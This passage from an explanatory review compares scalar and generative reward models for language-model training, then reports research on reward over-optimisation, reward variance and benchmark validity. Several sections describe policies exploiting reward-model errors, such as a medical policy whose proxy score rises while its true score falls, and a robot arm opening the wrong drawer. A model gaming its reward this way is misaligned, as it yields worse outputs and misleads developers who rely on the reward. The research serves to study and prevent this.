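Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar model they built from the same Gemma network and trained on all the data it could use. In the last column, DeepSeek-GRM writes 32 assessments, and a second reward model selects the better half for the vote.

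| Test | Scalar | DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | DeepSeek-GRM, filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 68.3% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| PPE Correctness (checkable answers) | 66.7% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 57.9% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% | 72.8% |

With one assessment, reasoning raises the average score by only 1.3 points and lowers scores on two of the four tests. Most of the final advantage comes from voting, which takes far more computation, and from the filter, which is itself a scalar model.

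A newer comparison holds more factors fixed. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained all their reward models from the same Qwen3 network with 4 billion parameters and on the same 43,201 examples. They had already removed examples whose labels were easy to predict from shallow features of the text. Their own method, LatentRM, combines the two approaches. One network writes an assessment $z$ of the responses $x$, and a scalar model reads both and gives the scores. Training maximises

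$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(\text{human ranking} \mid x, z)\big],$$

so it rewards the writer for assessments that help the scalar model reproduce the human ranking. If one assessment leads to a probability of 0.8 and another to 0.5, their logarithms are −0.22 and −0.69. The average is −0.46, so the first assessment becomes more likely and the second less likely.

The table gives agreement with human rankings on data from the training sources, measured by Kendall's τ, and accuracy on two unfamiliar benchmarks.

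| Reward model | Same sources (τ) | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 86.7% | 78.7% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Generative, before preference training | 0.497 | 86.9% | 79.7% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Generative, after preference training | 0.588 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 83.5% | 83.6% | 81.3% | 72.1% |

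The scalar model fits familiar data better than the generative ones but relies much more on style. Before preference training, the generative model does better than the scalar one on both unfamiliar benchmarks, so some of its advantage comes from abilities the language model already had. Preference training raises its accuracy on RM-Bench but lowers it on PPE Correctness. On PPE Correctness, the scalar model beats the trained generative model because it does better on code and instruction following, although the generative model is better at mathematics.

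LatentRM is almost equally accurate on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, as a model that ignored style would be, even though its loss has no term for style. This is strong evidence that reasoning and scalar scoring work well together. However, the ordinary scalar model scored each response separately, while the other three models processed all the responses together, so some of their advantage may come from direct comparison. Each result also comes from a single training run.

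Comparisons between published models are harder to interpret because their training data and base networks differ. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that reasoning reward models outperform scalar ones above 14 billion parameters, but some smaller reasoning models do worse than even weak scalar models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested subjective preferences in creative writing, using pairs chosen so that objective quality would not decide the answer. Scalar models were right 52.7% of the time, compared with 81.8% for generative reward models with explicit reasoning. Reasoning language models that were not specifically trained as reward models did not match that result, and 27-billion-parameter reward models did worse than 7-billion-parameter ones. Individual models' accuracy ranged from 18.2% to 92% across genres.

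### When reasoning leads to the wrong verdict, or the right one for bad reasons

*SLMJury* (2026) isolates the effect of longer reasoning by varying how many tokens the same small model can write. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged solutions to GSM-Plus mathematics problems, raising the limit from 10 to 8,192 tokens lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 85.5%. Many of the errors involved partly correct solutions with a wrong final answer, where the model followed the plausible steps and accepted the conclusion without checking it. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the same change raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

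A generative reward model can also reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and training that rewards only the verdict does nothing to discourage this. *R-Align* (2026) therefore gives a reward only when the verdict is correct and another model approves the reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) instead gives no reward for a wrong verdict and multiplies the reward for a correct one by a measure of how well the model's reasons match those given by people, with more credit for listing the matching reasons first. For example, if people gave two reasons and the model lists them first and third, the measure is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2$, or about 0.83. If the model lists them second and third, the measure falls to about 0.58.

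*Judging the Justification* (2026) trains a generative judge on the quality of its reasoning, without reference explanations. When several assessments reach the same correct verdict, its method, DeCert, favours those whose reasons are valid and support that verdict. DeCert did better than other generative judges on both familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks. Accuracy rose by up to 14.8 points on a measure that requires the verdict to stay correct when the two responses swap places. This suggests that checking the reasons can make the verdicts more robust as well as improve the explanations.

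### Is there one correct ranking?

Most of these tests assume that one response is better for everyone. *RMGAP* contains 1,097 cases in which the best response depends on what the user wants. For each original prompt, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Each property has five levels, and any two responses differ by at least eight levels in total. Each response is matched with a new prompt that asks for its style, so the other three responses are wrong choices for that prompt. For example, a formal, terse definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one suits a workshop for teenagers.

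On RMGAP, the best reward model, Qwen3-235B, chose the right response out of four in only 49.3% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Size helped only a little, as a 7-billion-parameter generative model reached 43.8% and the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B reached 49.2%. On writing, scalar models did better than generative ones of similar size, the opposite of the result in *Beyond Correctness*. The tasks differ, because RMGAP's prompts state which style the user wants. Many of the generative models tested on RMGAP are also general language models that output a judgement directly.

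In RMGAP, the preference stated in the prompt determines the correct ranking, so a reward model that uses the whole prompt could in principle do well. The benchmark's developers warn that language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and that real users may express preferences differently.

Real preference data often lack the information needed to predict a person's choice. If 60% of people prefer one answer to a political question and 40% prefer another, and the input doesn't identify the person, no reward model can predict more than 60% of their choices correctly. More data would only help it estimate the split, which a Bradley-Terry model represents as a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models judged some pairs in the PRISM dataset only moderately well, whether or not the models had trained on those pairs. These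 pairs included responses on politically charged topics. Such disagreement may also partly explain why WorldPM's predictions of human preferences did not improve with more data.

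## Whether a reward model that generalises also trains a better policy

Most of the evidence so far comes from ranking accuracy on fixed sets of response pairs. An accurate reward model can still train a policy badly. Errors on a few rare responses can ruin the policy, and even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy very slowly.

### How training finds rare errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The starting policy writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes quality with a spurious feature and scores the responses 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response gets the highest reward. Even so, the reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses drawn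 from the starting policy, because the third response is rare.

The table applies the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy.

| Penalty strength β | Share of worst response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
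| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Early in training, the policy mainly replaces the second response with the first, which is a real improvement. After that, it can raise its reward only by writing the worst response more often.

Fluri and colleagues study this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). According to *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), their result shows that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one. For instance, if the worst response in the example above were a hundred times rarer, the reward model would rank 99.9% of pairs correctly, but training without a penalty would still end with the policy giving the worst response every time.

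Low error guarantees a good policy if no response is too rare. Suppose every response makes up at least a share $p$ of the training data, and the learned reward is wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average. The errors on any two responses then add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$, so the response with the highest learned reward is at most $\varepsilon/p$ worse than the best one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 0.1$, the gap is at most 0.1. With $p = 0.0001$, the limit is 100, which is uninformative on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Almost any particular long text is extremely rare, so this guarantee is little use for language models.

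A penalty helps, but making the worst response rarer at the start adds surprisingly little protection. In the original example, the worst response becomes as common as the best one when the penalty weight β falls to about 0.006. If the worst response started out a hundred times rarer, this would happen at about 0.0026, so developers could weaken the penalty only 2.4 times further.

### Measuring over-optimisation

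Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this rise and fall. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones on its judgements. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. The true reward then followed

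$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad\text{for selecting the best of } n \text{ responses},$$
$$R = d\,(a - b\log d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A smaller $b$ means the true reward peaks later and higher. For selection, the peak comes at $d = a/2b$.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more preference data both led to higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Repeating the data four times had no effect, but four times as much new data helped substantially. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss came from model size or more data. This supports the view that better generalisation leads to better policies, at least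 when the held-out pairs resemble the policy's own responses, as they did here.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter standard and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They first proved a limit on the possible improvement in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

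Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues interpret $p$ as a measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts. Doubling $p$ has the same effect as doubling $M$, so better generalisation raises the limit, but only slowly.

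The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$ ($R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a straight line in $M$ fitted poorly (0.571). Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments tested selecting responses and reweighting them by reward, but not training a policy.

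*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in policy training, with rewards based on written lists of criteria. A policy trained on medical questions peaked at a true score of 31.2% on an unfamiliar medical test after about 240 training steps. The true score then fell, while the score used as the reward kept rising to 72%.

An imperfect reward model doesn't always produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant added to every reward, which leaves all rankings unchanged. Potential shaping and the faulty gridworld reward were harmless for similar reasons. The damage depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that training can make more common.

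### Why accurate rankings can train a policy slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a different problem, which arises even if every ranking is correct. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the responses that the policy currently writes to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big],$$

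where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while variance depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank all three correctly. If the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, a step of reinforcement learning changes that number in proportion to

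$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big).$$

For the best response, this is $\tfrac13 \times 1 = 0.33$ with the first reward model and $\tfrac13 \times 0.01 = 0.0033$ with the second. With the second, the learning signal is a hundred times weaker and the variance is 10,000 times smaller. Without a penalty, the weaker signal means the same improvement takes a hundred times as long.

Razin and colleagues prove that this slowness is general. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

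$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

The result applies to both the learned reward and the true one. When the variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat around the starting policy. Its higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. In the example, the lower bound grows about 22-fold, which is consistent with the actual hundredfold delay.

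Multiplying all the second model's rewards by 100 would fix this example, and researchers often normalise rewards for this reason. But normalising doesn't always help, because a reward model might score sensible text far above nonsense while giving nearly equal rewards to everything the policy actually writes. Rescaling rewards separately for each prompt would widen those small gaps, but it would also magnify any errors in them.

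Picking the best of several responses avoids this problem because it depends only on how the reward model ranks them. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for this use.

### Testing the effect of variance

To test the theorem, Razin and colleagues treated one reward model as the true reward and trained others on its labels. Some training sets contained responses from the policy, and others contained responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They then put all rewards on a common scale.

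| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. Its correlation with the average of the two was the highest, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward.

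The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because it comes from only a few reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, where policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

Variance also depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high reward only to good response A, and another only to good response B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B can learn quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. In experiments with four public reward models, the best one depended on the starting policy. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much.

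### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong reward can speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response (true reward 0.5) 60% of the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time and a useless one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.31. The update from the formula above is $0.6 \times 0.19 = 0.114$ for the mediocre response and $0.01 \times 0.69 = 0.007$ for the excellent one, so the policy first becomes more mediocre. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, only the excellent response becomes more likely. The paper proves that, without such an error, a policy can stay near mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time.

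They also prove that, for a fixed training time, errors on sufficiently rare responses hardly affect training. The longer training lasts, the rarer a response must be for its error to remain harmless, so the proof doesn't contradict the example of the rare bad response.

Ranking accuracy counts all of a reward model's errors equally. Shang and colleagues designed measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

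### How well benchmarks predict results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in selecting responses and training policies. For selection, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses in tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87.

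They then used 17 reward models to train policies, each starting from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had an average score of 54.1 before training. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their values aren't directly comparable.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Result of selection | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, with similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
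| Deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on another model, Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identifies very poor reward models, but a score above about 50 is a poor guide to which of the nine matched models will train the best policy. The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but they barely improved the policy. Without the three deliberately poor models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.7. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model. Reusing the finished reward model works badly, possibly in part because reward variance depends on the policy.

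Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found a stronger link in an earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained a policy with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. The reward models' accuracy on human preferences correlated with the policies' popularity at about 0.77. Giving more weight to the categories where a reward model did worst raised the correlation to 0.80, which fits the idea that a policy can exploit any weakness. Among these strong reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' popularity. The link was probably stronger partly because the training method was closer to selection than ordinary reinforcement learning is. Each reward model picked the highest-scoring of 16 responses from the starting policy, and the policy then learned from those fixed choices.

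How closely the benchmark resembles the task also matters. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but the link weakened when the test prompts differed from those used later. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policies trained with 17 reward models and tested on cultural knowledge. The reward models' scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while their scores on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

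A generative reward model's written reasons may be more informative than its verdicts about how well it will train a policy. *R-Align* compares two such models with almost equal accuracy on three benchmarks. One steadily improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, and the other made it much worse, although the reward rose in both cases. On one benchmark, the second model gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first. Across all the reward models tested, accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy performance. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. The comparison covers few reward models, several of them trained to give sound reasons, so the exact figures may not hold more widely.

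### A direct test of invariance

Luo and colleagues studied a robot arm that had to open the middle of three drawers. Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, scored a success above a failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. Only about a sixth of failures were of this kind, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

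They then trained the policy on four rewards, two of which appear below alongside a repaired version of Robometer. To repair it, they redrew each camera frame so that every object the instruction didn't mention was back in its original position, then used Robometer to score the new frames. This makes the reward invariant to movement of the other drawers. The simulation columns show changes in percentage points, and the robot columns show final rates.

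| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with redrawn frames | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With ordinary Robometer, success and wrong-drawer failures both rose, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The repair removed nearly all the extra failures without lowering success. Because the reward model and training method stayed the same, this is unusually direct evidence that invariance can produce a better policy. Paraphrase training had earlier had a similar benefit for selecting text.

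The repair works only if the instruction mentions everything that matters. If the arm knocked over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the redrawn frames would show the glass still standing.

Luo and colleagues can also predict the problem before training. They sort the starting policy's attempts by outcome and compare the average rewards. They predict that an outcome will become more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. In a second task, where the arm had to stack a particular cube, they used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube stacks. Training raised these from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. The rule's predictions held in all nine studies where they tried it.
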